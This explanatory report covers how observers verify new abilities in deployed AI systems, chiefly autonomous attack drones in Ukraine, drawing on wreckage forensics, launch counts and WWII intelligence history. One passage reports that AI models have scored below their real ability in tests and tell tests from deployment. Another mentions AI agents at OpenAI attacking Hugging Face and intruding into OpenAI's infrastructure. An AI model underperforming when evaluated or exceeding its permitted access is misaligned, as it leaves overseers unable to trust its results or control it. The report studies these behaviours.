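# Verifying capability gains in deployed AI systems from operational logs and field data

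## What is being verified, and who can see it

Verifying capability gains in deployed AI systems means using evidence from real use to find out whether a system in service can now do something it could not do before. The systems of most concern are weapons and AI models whose new abilities could be dangerous. Investigators work from wreckage, radio signals, footage, counts of strikes and interceptions, and the records that machines and their operators make. Armed forces, intelligence services, AI companies and journalists all do this work, each with access to different parts of the evidence.

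The basic difficulty is that nobody can tell from the outside whether an attack drone is being piloted or is operating autonomously. Two drones of the same model have the same airframe, camera and warhead, but a pilot may steer one by radio and decide what it hits, while the other finds and attacks a target without a pilot's decision. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Altmann (2024) points out that the same machine can fill both roles and that only the control software differs. Kallenborn (2025) writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that lethal autonomy might be "just a setting" on some drones, so the same aircraft could be piloted one day and autonomous the next.

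Something like this may already have happened. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that drones in this mode killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The claim became public only in June 2026, about two years later, and was still unconfirmed in August. Photographs of the drones would not have revealed the mode.

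### Capability, performance and the records of use

Arms controllers agree that verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) takes this definition from United Nations usage. Here the term has a slightly wider meaning, because often no obligation exists yet and the observer just wants to know what the other side can now do.

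Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert survey by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines it in nearly the same way but also includes how competently the system does the task. The conditions are part of the claim because a drone that recognises trucks on an open road in July may fail to recognise them under snow.

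Performance is what a system achieved in recorded use, and it depends on operators, targets and opponents as well as on the system. A capability gain is an increase, between two dates or versions, in what the system itself can do. Field observers can record only performance, so they have to infer capability from it.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in self-driving cars. California required companies testing these cars to report their mileage and their "disengagements", the times when the automated driving was switched off or a human took over. Because the companies chose different vehicles, roads and testing strategies, a low disengagement rate could come from good software or from easy roads. The regulator did not offer the reports as a ranking.

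A military figure has the same weakness. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes using AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The guidance may have improved, or the army may have launched ten times as many drones that carry it. To distinguish between these explanations, one needs to know the exposure, which is the number of opportunities for success or failure, such as sorties, engagements, tasks or miles.

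The inference uses two kinds of evidence, operational logs and field data. An operational log is a record that a system or its operator makes during real use, such as flight data, commands, or the transcript of what an AI agent read and did at each step. Logs often include telemetry, the measurements a system transmits or stores about its own state. Field data is evidence of real use from outside those logs, such as wreckage, radio signals, footage, damage and incident reports. The distinction depends on what made the record, not who holds it, so a flight log an enemy technician extracts from a crashed drone is still an operational log. The owner, meaning the state, armed force or company that operates the system, normally holds the logs.

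### Four claims inside one

The claim "This drone can now choose its own targets" can mean four things, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

The Tern is a hypothetical attack drone that pilots have flown by radio for a year. An analyst on the opposing side now suspects that newer Terns can search an area and attack fuel trucks by themselves. That would be autonomous targeting, in which the machine selects and engages a target without a human choosing or confirming it.

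The narrowest version of the suspicion is that at least one Tern has the ability. A single well-preserved wreck could be enough to confirm this. If its computer holds a program that picks out fuel trucks and steers towards them, with no step where a person confirms the choice, then somebody has built the ability and installed it.

The program may be half finished, so the analyst needs evidence from attacks to judge whether it works. Useful evidence would be a Tern with no radio link turning to follow a truck that drove into the area after launch, because nobody could have given the drone that truck's position in advance. Even this could be luck, since a drone that dives at any large vehicle will sometimes hit a fuel truck. The analyst therefore needs several cases, including misses as well as hits.

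In the autumn of 2026, Ukrainian specialists had a magnetometer, a sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field, which they had taken from a Russian Geran attack drone (Kyiv Independent, *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, 2026). They suspected that it could hold the drone on course when jamming blocks satellite navigation, but even with the part in hand they could not yet confirm what it did.

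To claim that the army has fielded the ability widely, the analyst needs many recovered drones from a reasonable spread of places and dates. If two of sixty Terns recovered along the whole front have the program, it looks like a trial. Forty-five of sixty would look like standard equipment, unless all sixty came from one unit that got the new version first. Even a good specimen cannot show on its own how widely the ability is used. In 2025 the same Ukrainian institution received an intact jet-powered Geran that had run out of fuel and landed in sand. Its examiners could tell that the jet version existed, but not whether Russia would use it in large numbers. By the summer of 2026, jet-powered drones were attacking Ukraine daily.

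The last claim, that the Tern is better than before, requires a comparison. Suppose that Terns hit a truck in 40 of 200 sorties in spring and 90 of 300 in autumn, raising the success rate from 20 to 30 percent. If the defenders moved half their guns elsewhere over the summer, the old software might have done just as well in autumn. To show that an ability is entirely new, the analyst must find the program for it in newer Terns and have opened enough older ones to know that they lacked it. Otherwise, the program may have been in use before anyone looked for it.

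Establishing one of these claims usually doesn't establish the others. An army can send out a thousand Terns with a program that hardly ever finds a truck, and a much better version can exist in only three prototypes. About the only safe inference is from "it works" to "it is present".

### Why observers turn to evidence from use

Arms inspectors have usually looked for weapons before anyone fires them. That suits nuclear weapons, where a violation may involve something as conspicuous as a hall of uranium centrifuges. Autonomous weapons need far less equipment, and Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Altmann thinks inspectors could still check a ban on all armed drones, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible from outside. But around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon, so inspectors are left with checking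 the software.

An inspector could ask to read the weapon's software. Altmann expects armed forces to refuse this as much too intrusive, and Mittelsteadt adds that it might not help. Even skilled engineers can fail to understand programs produced by machine learning, and AI leaves no visible sign when it runs. Reading only part of the software also provides weak evidence, because the undisclosed part could contain a program that controls the weapon.

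Mittelsteadt still sees a way that inspection might work. A drone is a collection of subsystems, and an inspector could examine only the one that releases the weapon and trace where its commands come from. If they come only from open parts of the system that lead back to a human, the drone passes. If they can come from a closed part, the inspector has to assume that an AI might be sending them. The owner could keep most of its secrets, but the drone would need cleanly separated parts, and Mittelsteadt concedes that many current systems are too interconnected. The method seems least promising for cheap drones whose makers change the design every two or three months, as the Ukrainian specialists say Russia can do with the Geran.

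Altmann and Mittelsteadt agree that the owner can load a new version of the system as soon as the inspector has left, so even a thorough inspection goes out of date. Mittelsteadt looks for technical ways to detect the change afterwards. Altmann regards advance confirmation as virtually impossible and proposes using sealed records to check, after each attack, whether it was under human control.

The other alternative is to test the system before deployment, which is the usual approach for general-purpose AI models. Bengio and colleagues find that such tests often fail to predict behaviour in real use. A model can get multiple-choice questions right through shortcuts. In some experiments, models have scored below their real ability, and models increasingly distinguish tests from actual deployment. Errors can also go undetected when scores look normal. In one experiment they describe, models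 tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models.

The problem is plainer in weapons tests. In the Ukrainian ministry's September trials, the Hindustan Times reports, a drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A drone that passes has a real capability under those conditions, but its performance against a camouflaged truck, in smoke and under fire, has to be observed at the front. Tests still have a great advantage because the tester controls the conditions and can repeat them.

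Nobody controls the conditions in the field. Evidence from use arrives late, and an ability that the owner holds in reserve leaves none. People mostly collect this evidence for other purposes, such as repairing equipment or meeting a reporting rule. Lin and colleagues stress that someone decided which events to log and how to define them, so an apparent difference between two systems may partly be a difference in record-keeping.

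### Four observer positions

What an observer can establish depends heavily on where that observer stands. The table sets out four positions in their typical form.

| Observer | Can see | Cannot see, or sees poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Logs, telemetry, software versions, orders, number of launches | The end of any flight that sent nothing back; changes on the opponent's side |
| Invited inspector | Original logs within an agreed scope; staff who can explain them | Events outside the scope; whether the owner handed over everything |
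| Opposing intelligence service | Wreckage, radio signals, damage, its own interceptions | Launches that left no trace on its side; the owner's orders, unless it intercepts them; well-protected code |
| Outside researcher or journalist | Footage, public incident reports, interviews, material that others choose to show | Most logs and wreckage at first hand; number of launches |

The owner is best placed to show that a system has improved, because the owner knows the exposure. Armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, according to Altmann. In the civilian case that Lin and colleagues discuss, an analysis of the self-driving company Waymo could compare crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver against a benchmark for human drivers because it had the mileage, which public crash databases lack. But the owner also has an interest in the result. Lin and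 colleagues do not dismiss owners' analyses for that reason, but they ask for open definitions and methods, and for independent replication where feasible.

The owner doesn't see everything either. In July 2026, a drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Whoever launched it knew where they had sent it, but it had no radio link back to them, so they probably had no record of what its software picked out.

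An invited inspector does not share the owner's stake in the result, but sees the owner's records on the owner's terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August 2026, describes an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, and took no payment from OpenAI for the work. They spent six days on the company's premises and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. This access was unusually good, but the agreed scope covered only June 26 to July 13 and excluded earlier incidents during training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published account, though the investigators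 stated that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions.

An opposing intelligence service can examine whatever lands on its side of the front line without the operator's permission. These systems are sometimes in excellent condition, which puts the service in a strong position to establish whether an ability is present. It can also work out the earliest date a system could have been finished. Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026) draws on a Ukrainian intelligence report about a Geran shot down in August 2026. The wreck contained nearly 100 foreign components, and 12 had markings that showed when they were made. The latest dated from March 2026, so Russia must have finished the drone after that. It is harder to find out how the parts work together. Specialists whom the Kyiv Independent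 visited said that reconstruction can take months or even years, and that some electronic parts are nearly impossible to decipher without proprietary information that the manufacturers are often unwilling to share.

Researchers and journalists mostly see what someone in one of the other positions lets them see. The Kyiv Independent's reporters entered that institution on condition that they not identify it or the people inside. The New York Times article on Zaporizhzhia, which the San Juan Daily Star carried, relied on people who said they had examined the drone's code for its account of what the drone had been trained to attack. One exception is Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons and examines recovered components directly. Public databases are of limited help. The US crash reports for automated vehicles may be incomplete or unverified at first, can include the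 same crash more than once, and do not include the miles driven.

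## Reading recovered weapons for new abilities

When a drone comes down on enemy ground, its owner cannot easily retrieve it, so investigators may be able to examine it even if the owner refuses to hand over its logs. They call this work drone forensics, and both armies and police forces practise it. INTERPOL has published a framework for officers who respond to drone incidents, and SWGDE, a working group of digital-evidence specialists, published *Best Practices for Drone Forensics* in 2024. In the RUSI Journal, Kallenborn and Plichta describe the field as an important new method for national and global security.

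Police usually examine a recovered drone to learn who flew it and where it went. An intelligence service also wants to know what the drone could do, so it has to infer the purpose of the parts. At the Ukrainian Defence Ministry institution that the Kyiv Independent visited, specialists first document a drone's basic features. They then dismantle it, map its internal systems, trace the components to their manufacturers and work out what each part does. If a memory chip has survived, examiners can also try to extract its data. The last step is to judge how many other drones have the same change.

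### From crash site to function

Documenting a weapon's remains at the site ties the parts to a date, a place and an attack. On 10 and 11 January 2024, a field team from Conflict Armament Research documented the remains of a ballistic missile that had struck Kharkiv earlier that month. The organisation concluded from several unusual features that North Korea had made the missile. Attack drones often leave much less to document, because they blow themselves up when they reach their targets. Kallenborn adds that sophisticated military drones may also have self-destruct functions meant to stop investigators from examining them.

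Investigators can dismantle a recovered drone to identify its parts, then map how they connect. If a camera feeds only a radio transmitter, its pictures are for somebody on the ground. If it feeds the computer that steers the drone, the drone may be using the pictures itself, though the connection doesn't show who picks the target.

Examiners also need older specimens for comparison before they can call anything new. In July 2023, Conflict Armament Research inspected the remains of two Geran-2 drones, the Russian version of the Iranian Shahed-136. It compared their design and key components with those of drones it had documented earlier in Ukraine, and judged that Russia had begun to build its own. Two wrecks were enough because the claim was only that Russian-built versions existed. Leaked documents from the Russian factory at Alabuga are consistent with this conclusion. *Highlights of Institute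 Assessment of Alabuga Drone Documents*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that the factory had planned to open a quality control department that July.

Markings on components show who made them and when. The makers matter mostly to people who enforce sanctions, but the dates help establish when a design changed. In April 2023, Conflict Armament Research found a voltage converter in a Shahed with a marking that dated it to between 9 and 15 January of that year. *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a much shorter gap between production and use. Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran on 15 October 2025, one week after workers had installed its satellite receiver.

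The Ukrainian specialists showed their visitors antenna chips whose markings had been scratched off. They said they could still identify such chips, but that it takes specialised equipment and time they are short of. Even a part with a legible label may reveal little about what the drone can do. DroneXL (2026) relays a Ukrainian military intelligence list of the parts in the newer Geran-5. The list includes a tracker built around a Raspberry Pi, a cheap general-purpose computer. Other Gerans have used a Raspberry Pi to report their position, but the board could run almost any program, so an examiner needs the program itself to tell what the board does in a particular drone.

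Extracting stored data is therefore the most valuable step when it succeeds. Kallenborn writes that a recovered drone may hold flight logs, altitude data, images and video, which can show what it did on its last flight as well as what was installed on it. But Parmar and Chaudhary's *A Comprehensive Forensic Framework for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Investigations* (2026) names four obstacles: varied hardware, proprietary data formats, encryption, and volatile storage, which loses its contents when the power goes off. They tested their method on a DJI Mavic 3 Classic, a commercial camera drone. Kallenborn notes that examiners may have reference copies of the storage for commercial models but have none for military drones. *Drone Forensics*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, advises analysts to examine the remote controller and the mobile device along with the aircraft. An opposing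 army rarely gets the controller or mobile device, because they stay with the pilot.

Without the program or the logs, examiners have to infer function from hardware. R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran British scientific intelligence on new German weapons in the Second World War, gives an example in *The Scientific Intelligencer* of how much one detail can reveal. In 1943 and 1944, British experts thought that the Germans' new long-range rocket must weigh about 80 tons, because the only practicable rockets they knew burned cordite inside a thick steel case. Then a trial rocket fell in Sweden. Engineers who saw the fragments reported a pump that seemed to be lubricated by the fuel it was pumping, which reminded Jones's group of textbook machinery for liquefying gases. Jones's group concluded that the rocket burned liquid oxygen. Of their hundreds of reports from agents and prisoners, many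 of them bogus, they then kept only the five that mentioned liquid oxygen. All five described a light rocket, and from them the group correctly worked out that it weighed 12 tons and carried a one-ton warhead.

Jones also describes a case in which his group drew a wrong conclusion from correct observations. Each launching site for the German flying bomb had one fuel store, divided into two carefully separated halves. The Germans were known to use hydrogen peroxide and a permanganate, which had to be kept apart, and men used to handling these chemicals had joined the flying bomb regiment. The store could also hold enough peroxide to send twenty bombs to London, the number usually kept at a site. Jones's group tentatively concluded that the bomb had a peroxide rocket motor. But the chemicals drove the launching catapult, and the bombs arrived with their tanks already full of ordinary fuel.

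### The receiver in the Heinkel

Jones's best-known case began with a piece of equipment with a harmless-sounding label. In early 1940, he was looking for a German device that would let bombers find their targets at night. HistoryNet describes the clues in full. British intelligence had hidden microphones in the cells of captured airmen, and one pilot had mentioned an "X-Device" for bombing targets the crew could not see. Another German airman was carrying a scrap of paper giving a bearing of 315 degrees for a radio beacon called Knickebein. Because an ordinary beacon transmits in all directions and has no fixed bearing, Jones suspected a narrow beam that a bomber could fly along, releasing its bombs when it crossed a second beam.

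In June, British codebreakers read a German message that placed "Cleves Knickebein" at coordinates near Retford, a town in central England. An RAF team rushed there to look for spies and found nobody. Jones realised that Cleves, a German town near the Dutch border, could be where the transmitter was, and that a German aircraft over Retford had probably picked up its signal.

Jones still did not know what the bomber used to receive the beam. A captured mechanic had told another prisoner that the British would never find the device, which Jones took to mean that it was disguised in the aircraft. He turned to the inspection report on a Heinkel He 111 bomber that the British had captured largely intact. The bomber's radio equipment included a blind-landing receiver. In a blind-landing system, a pilot to one side of the runway hears short tones and a pilot to the other side hears long ones. On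 the centre line the two merge into a steady note. This is in effect a beam, but it normally reaches about 30 miles, and Retford was 300 miles from Cleves. Jones telephoned the engineer who had examined the receiver and asked if there was anything unusual about it. The engineer said it was "much more sensitive than you would ever need."

The excessive sensitivity could have been over-engineering, but the RAF could test Jones's explanation by sending up an aircraft to look for the beams. *Beams from Germany*, a short history by the US National Security Agency (NSA), records that the first search flights found nothing and that aerial reconnaissance of Cleves found no likely antenna. A leading authority on radio waves also objected that such a beam could not bend far enough round the Earth to reach a bomber over England. Jones recalls in his 1947 lecture *Scientific Intelligence* that this opinion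 nearly got the decisive flight cancelled, and that only Churchill's personal order kept the search going. On the night of 21 June (a day later in the NSA history), an aircraft detected the beams, one of them about 500 yards wide, on the expected frequencies and in the expected place.

Jones had still made two mistakes. He thought the mechanic meant that the X-Device was hidden, when the mechanic meant that nobody who examined it would work out its purpose. He also treated the X-Device and Knickebein as one system, when the X-Device was separate and more accurate. The British learned to jam Knickebein, but the X-Device went on working, and on 14 November 1940 German crews used it to mark Coventry for nearly 500 other bombers. British jammers were by then transmitting against the X-Device as well, with no effect. The British found out why from another recovered aircraft, which had run out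 of fuel and landed on an English beach, where the tide damaged it while the army and the navy argued over who had the right to capture it. Its receiver filtered out the British jamming signal, which used the wrong tone. Jones had understood what the device was for, but the British could learn how to jam it only by examining one.

Knickebein used a modified version of landing equipment that crews already knew, so most of the bomber force could use it. The X-Device needed separate installation and special training, and only one unit had it. An examiner who finds a new ability in standard equipment has some reason to expect it elsewhere in the fleet.

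### What the Geran finds supported

The Ukrainian institution's collection covers four years of changes to the Geran. The earliest camera its specialists showed the reporters was a Canon from a late-2022 drone. It was still in its original casing, and somebody had glued the settings in place so that vibration would not move them. A Sony from a few months later had no casing, and its lens and wiring were exposed. Some drones have "E" or "EE" on their tail fins, which the specialists believe stands for "experiment".

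The Geran-3 that arrived intact in 2025 had a camera, a mesh modem, and a jet engine in place of a propeller. The modem is a radio that passes video and commands from drone to drone. With enough of these relays in the air, an operator can watch the video, change targets in flight and pursue a moving train. The body carried handwritten greetings "from the engineers", apparently to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, so its builders seem to have expected specialists to examine it.

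The table compares these finds, the later launch counts and the magnetometer with the four claims: that an ability exists, that it works, that the army has fielded it widely, and that it is better than before.

| Find | Supports | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Canon, then Sony camera | Cameras were present; the way of fitting them had changed | Whether the pictures were better or more useful; how many drones had them |
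| "E" and "EE" marks | Some drones were probably trial versions | What was on trial; whether it worked |
| Intact Geran-3 | Jet engine and mesh modem were present; the aircraft could fly | Whether the relay network worked; whether Russia would build many |
| Launch counts from summer 2026 | Russia had fielded jet drones widely | What equipment each one had |
| Magnetometer | The sensor was present | Its purpose, its benefit and its spread |

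The meaning of the "E" is uncertain. CSIS lists "Э", the first letter of the Russian word for experiment, among the series letters that the two Russian factories have used. If that is the mark the specialists have seen, it may identify a production series, whether or not that series began as an experiment.

An Iranian-made jet-powered Shahed, the Shahed-238, appeared in Ukraine before the Geran-3, as early as January 2024 according to CSIS. The 2025 specimen gave physical proof that Russia had its own version. It also had a modem that let an operator steer the drone over long distances instead of leaving it on a preset course. The relay depends on having other drones nearby, so a single aircraft could not demonstrate it. The evidence for it came from observers who saw Gerans flying in circles to pass commands deeper into Ukraine.

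The magnetometer shows how one part can support a small claim or a large one. Adevărul's *Fără GPS, dar tot ajung la țintă*, a Romanian report from December 2026, describes an October announcement by Ukrainian military intelligence that the new Geran-4 had a unit called MOX, built around an American magnetic sensor. The unit corrected gyroscope drift in the inertial module, which tracks the drone's movement when satellite signals fail. If this is the sensor on the laboratory's table, its purpose is to make an existing navigation method more accurate.

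UNN's *Russia wants to teach its missiles to navigate* reports Beskrestnov's view that Russia has begun to study a more ambitious use, navigation by the Earth's magnetic field itself. Local rocks distort the field, and an aircraft with a detailed map of these distortions could compare its readings with the map to find its position. Both uses need a magnetometer, but only this one needs the map, so a map in a recovered drone's memory would be much better evidence for it than another sensor.

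The Geran's satellite antennas are stronger evidence that it got better at a particular task than these finds, none of which proves it. To resist jamming, the drone combines signals from several antenna elements. According to CSIS, an array can cancel one fewer source of interference than it has elements, so four elements can handle three jammers and sixteen can handle fifteen. The Geran had four elements in mid-2023, and some had sixteen by March 2025. An examiner can estimate an improvement by counting the elements on a wreck, without having seen the drone fly.

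The element count gives only the theoretical limit, though. An eight-element antenna that other Russian weapons were using in 2024 apparently consisted of two four-element modules side by side. What seems to be a Russian technical report blamed this layout for heavy drone losses and recommended a ring of eight elements instead. An analyst who only counted elements would have rated both designs the same.

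### From one specimen to a fleet

One recovered drone is weak evidence about an army's whole fleet. If a share *p* of the fleet has a feature, and *n* recovered drones are a random sample, the chance that none of them has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one drone in ten has the feature, ten wrecks will all lack it about 35 percent of the time, and thirty wrecks about 4 percent of the time. Finding the feature in a single wreck is compatible with almost any share, since even if only one drone in twenty had it, there would be a 5 percent chance of finding it in the first wreck.

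Recovered drones are also a biased sample. The best specimens are those that failed to explode, and a drone is more likely to end up in a field if jamming has thrown it off course. If half the fleet gets a better antenna, more of those drones will reach their targets and explode, so fewer of them will be recovered intact. A successful change can therefore be rarer among the drones a laboratory examines than among those in use at the front.

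Russia builds Gerans at two sites, Alabuga and Izhevsk, which have sometimes solved the same problem in different ways. CSIS finds that Izhevsk's drones tend to be better made, while Alabuga has been more willing to add improvised devices. Ten wrecks from Alabuga may therefore be no guide to Izhevsk's drones, so examiners should count wrecks by series letter and factory before they generalise.

The Ukrainian specialists also look at workmanship. They suspect an experiment if a part was improvised and attached to a finished drone, and the start of regular production if the drone was built to carry it. The history of one modem supports this rule but also shows its weakness. A Geran that came down in November 2023 had a 4G modem, a mobile-phone data link, in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin. Ukrainian analysts thought the modem reported the drone's position, so that the Russians could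 see where transmissions stopped and route later drones around the air defences there. By early 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence was finding a standard version with a Raspberry Pi and two modems, and by the end of that year this version was installed inside the drone's body.

Workmanship can mislead an examiner about whether a device is on trial or in wide use. In June 2025 almost all Gerans carried a mesh modem, but it was still taped to the outside, as a trial device might be. Finding the same modem in many wrecks was better evidence that it was in wide use. A Starlink satellite terminal was found on a Geran in September 2024 but never became standard equipment. Nobody could have known from the hardware on the day of recovery which of the two devices would last. By early 2026 mesh modems were on Gerans of every series, which is about as strong as evidence from wreckage gets, because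 it covers both factories.

The decisive evidence on the jet drones came from launch counts. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*, Censor.NET's summary of an article by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, reports around 350 launches in June and 1,500 in July. In the last full week of November, Russia launched 1,126 jet drones, nearly 60 percent of its long-range drones that week, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

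This fleet differed from the 2025 specimen. The Geran-3 had a jet engine in an airframe designed for a propeller, and according to CSIS the frame was too weak for the forces at the higher speed. Russia redesigned it, introduced the Geran-4 and Geran-5 in 2026, and by August had stopped making the Geran-3, according to Ukrainian intelligence. The specimen had correctly indicated the engine and the modem, but a forecast of Geran-3 numbers based on it would have been wrong.

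### The time an examination takes

The Ukrainian specialists estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia needs two or three months to make a further modification. Russia may therefore make one to three more changes before the countermeasure is ready. The specialists call this interval a "window of opportunity" for Russia, which can mass-produce a useful change before Ukraine can counter it.

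Examiners can list a recovered weapon's parts quickly. Russia first used the Geran-5 on 11 January 2026, and Ukrainian military intelligence published a page on its components eight days later, DroneXL reports. It takes longer to work out what the parts do, find a weakness, and build a countermeasure in quantity. Examiners can shorten the delay by starting before they are sure, but they risk wasting scarce months on another find like the Starlink terminal.

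Analysts must also persuade others that a correct finding is right. Jones argued in his lecture that an intelligence service has to give warning at the right moment, because commanders stop listening after too many early alarms. He had seen a premature alarm ruin the response to a new weapon. Texty's journalists concluded that Ukraine's leaders had not anticipated the jet drones of 2026. Yet Defence Ministry specialists had held an intact one since 2025, and Ukrainian military intelligence had reported around the start of 2025 that Russia was setting up a production line for them.

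## Deciding whether the machine or a person chose the target

An examiner can find a camera and a computer in a drone's wreckage, but establishing that the drone chose its own target is harder because that depends on what happened during its last flight. A strike that looks autonomous has three other possible explanations, all involving a person.

A pilot may have steered the drone the whole way, by radio, over a mobile phone network or through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. Someone may have entered coordinates before launch, so that the drone flew there and exploded without needing a link. Or a pilot may have picked the target on a video screen and let the machine steer the final stretch by itself. Until recently, machine vision was used on a large scale only for this final stretch, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026).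 Mint reports that its main purpose was to keep drones working despite jamming.

These can be called piloted, preset and confirmed strikes. In an autonomous strike, no person chose or confirmed the target. Preset, confirmed and autonomous strikes can look the same from the ground in their last seconds, because in each the drone dives with nobody steering it.

### What each clue can rule out

Kallenborn has proposed several signs of autonomy that investigators could look for, and Ukrainian examiners have relied on a few more. The table shows how well each sign fits the four explanations.

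| Finding | Piloted | Preset | Confirmed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a moving target faster than a person could | No | No | Yes, after confirmation | Yes |
| Hundreds of drones attack at once | Unlikely | Yes | Unlikely | Yes |
| No radio signals | Only with a cable | Yes | With a cable, or after confirmation | Yes |
| No receiver and no cable | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI chip | Possible | Possible | Expected | Expected |
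| Stored images of terrain | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Code lists kinds of target to recognise | Possible | Not expected | Yes | Yes |

If a truck swerves and the drone corrects its course faster than a person watching a video feed could, software is steering. Kallenborn thinks suitable sensors might detect such fast corrections. But the software may be following a truck that a pilot selected ten seconds earlier, so a fast reaction does not show whether the software or a person chose the target. Fast evasion is even weaker evidence, because a drone can dodge by itself on the way to coordinates that a person typed in. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relays a report that Russia had started training the V2U, a small attack drone, to dodge interceptors.

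A large number of drones is similarly weak evidence that a machine chose the target. People could hardly steer hundreds of drones at the same time, but Kallenborn notes that drones on preset satellite-navigation routes can arrive in the same numbers. Stronger evidence would be a large group changing its behaviour in response to something unexpected. The size of a small group is very little evidence, since seven drones may each have their own pilot.

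Radio silence is weaker evidence than it used to be that a machine chose the target. Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian defence adviser, says that Russia is testing a fibre-optic version of the Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) explains that such a drone would emit no radio signal even though a person was flying it. A drone in a confirmed strike can also go silent once the pilot has handed over control, so listeners need to have monitored the whole flight. They may also miss a drone that communicates through the mobile network, because its signals are mixed with those of ordinary phones.

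According to Kallenborn, a recovered drone that seems unable to receive remote input is strong evidence of autonomous operation. If the drone also had no cable, nobody could have piloted it or confirmed its target in flight. It could still have followed a preset route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. Examiners need a reasonably complete drone to judge this, because an explosion can tear off an antenna.

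Finding a radio receiver in a drone's wreckage does little to show that a person was in control. According to Small Wars Journal, ten Ukrainian drones in an unconfirmed 2024 test near Chasiv Yar cut their communications link, then searched for targets and attacked them. Their wrecks would have contained a radio, and an examiner could easily have mistaken them for piloted drones.

Kallenborn considers the absence of an AI chip strong evidence that a drone cannot target autonomously, but its presence inconclusive, because a drone can use the chip to follow a target that a person has chosen. It can also use the chip to navigate, by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the ground. Those pictures therefore don't show how the drone picks a target.

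A list of target types in the code is better evidence that the machine chose the target, but software that recognises targets can also assist a pilot. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes onboard recognition as a way to lock on to targets up to two kilometres away and to reduce the workload of soldiers at the front. Such a program may only mark possible targets on a screen for a person to accept or reject.

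No single finding in the table is enough to show that the machine chose the target, but two together are nearly enough. If a drone had no link of any kind, nobody could have piloted it or confirmed its target. If its code also lists things to recognise and attack, it was probably not following a preset route, because a drone that just flies to coordinates doesn't need such a list. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia reported both findings.

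### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, failed to clear an apartment building and exploded against its wall. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. A New York Times investigation published on 24 August concluded that no person had made the drone's final choice of target.

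The newspaper relied on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. One of the officials was Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences. Everyone who had examined the wreckage was therefore on Ukraine's side in the war, but no one else had access to it.

Their reasoning began with the missing antennas. A standard Molniya has a radio link to its operator, but these drones had none, only a camera and a computer. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and air defence officials said that none of them was transmitting. This makes it unlikely that the drones had antennas that broke off in the crash.

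The computers were Jetson Orins, small Nvidia modules for robots and machine vision that cost a few hundred dollars. The data was not encrypted, so the experts could see the pictures of terrain that the drone used to stay on course. They also read the code, which they said specified the kinds of object that the drone had learned to recognise and attack. Rzeczpospolita reports that these included propane tanks, and Mint mentions petrol stations.

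From this the investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that, once it was close, the software was to choose the exact target, probably the propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the software to the newspaper as a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

Investigators were lucky to be able to read the code. Beskrestnov said that an AI Molniya shot down over the region that same month had a circuit meant to destroy it if anyone opened the top cover. If the circuits had worked every time, or the builders had encrypted the data, investigators might have found little more than a camera, a chip and no antenna. A drone that flies a preset route and checks its position by camera would have the same features.

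Outsiders confirmed part of the account. Ukraine's domestic intelligence agency showed the reporters two guidance systems with damaged but recognisable Jetson parts. The reporters photographed them, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its own. The newspaper had to trust the people who had read the code about what it contained.

It is less clear how much of this evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. Rzeczpospolita reports that the two drones the reporters saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and Meduza notes that the article does not show the fatal drone's wreckage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators read modules "from this attack and from intact test drones". About six drones flew in the group, so a module from the attack may have come from a drone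 other than the fatal one. It is reasonable to assume that drones from one group had the same software, but this is still an assumption.

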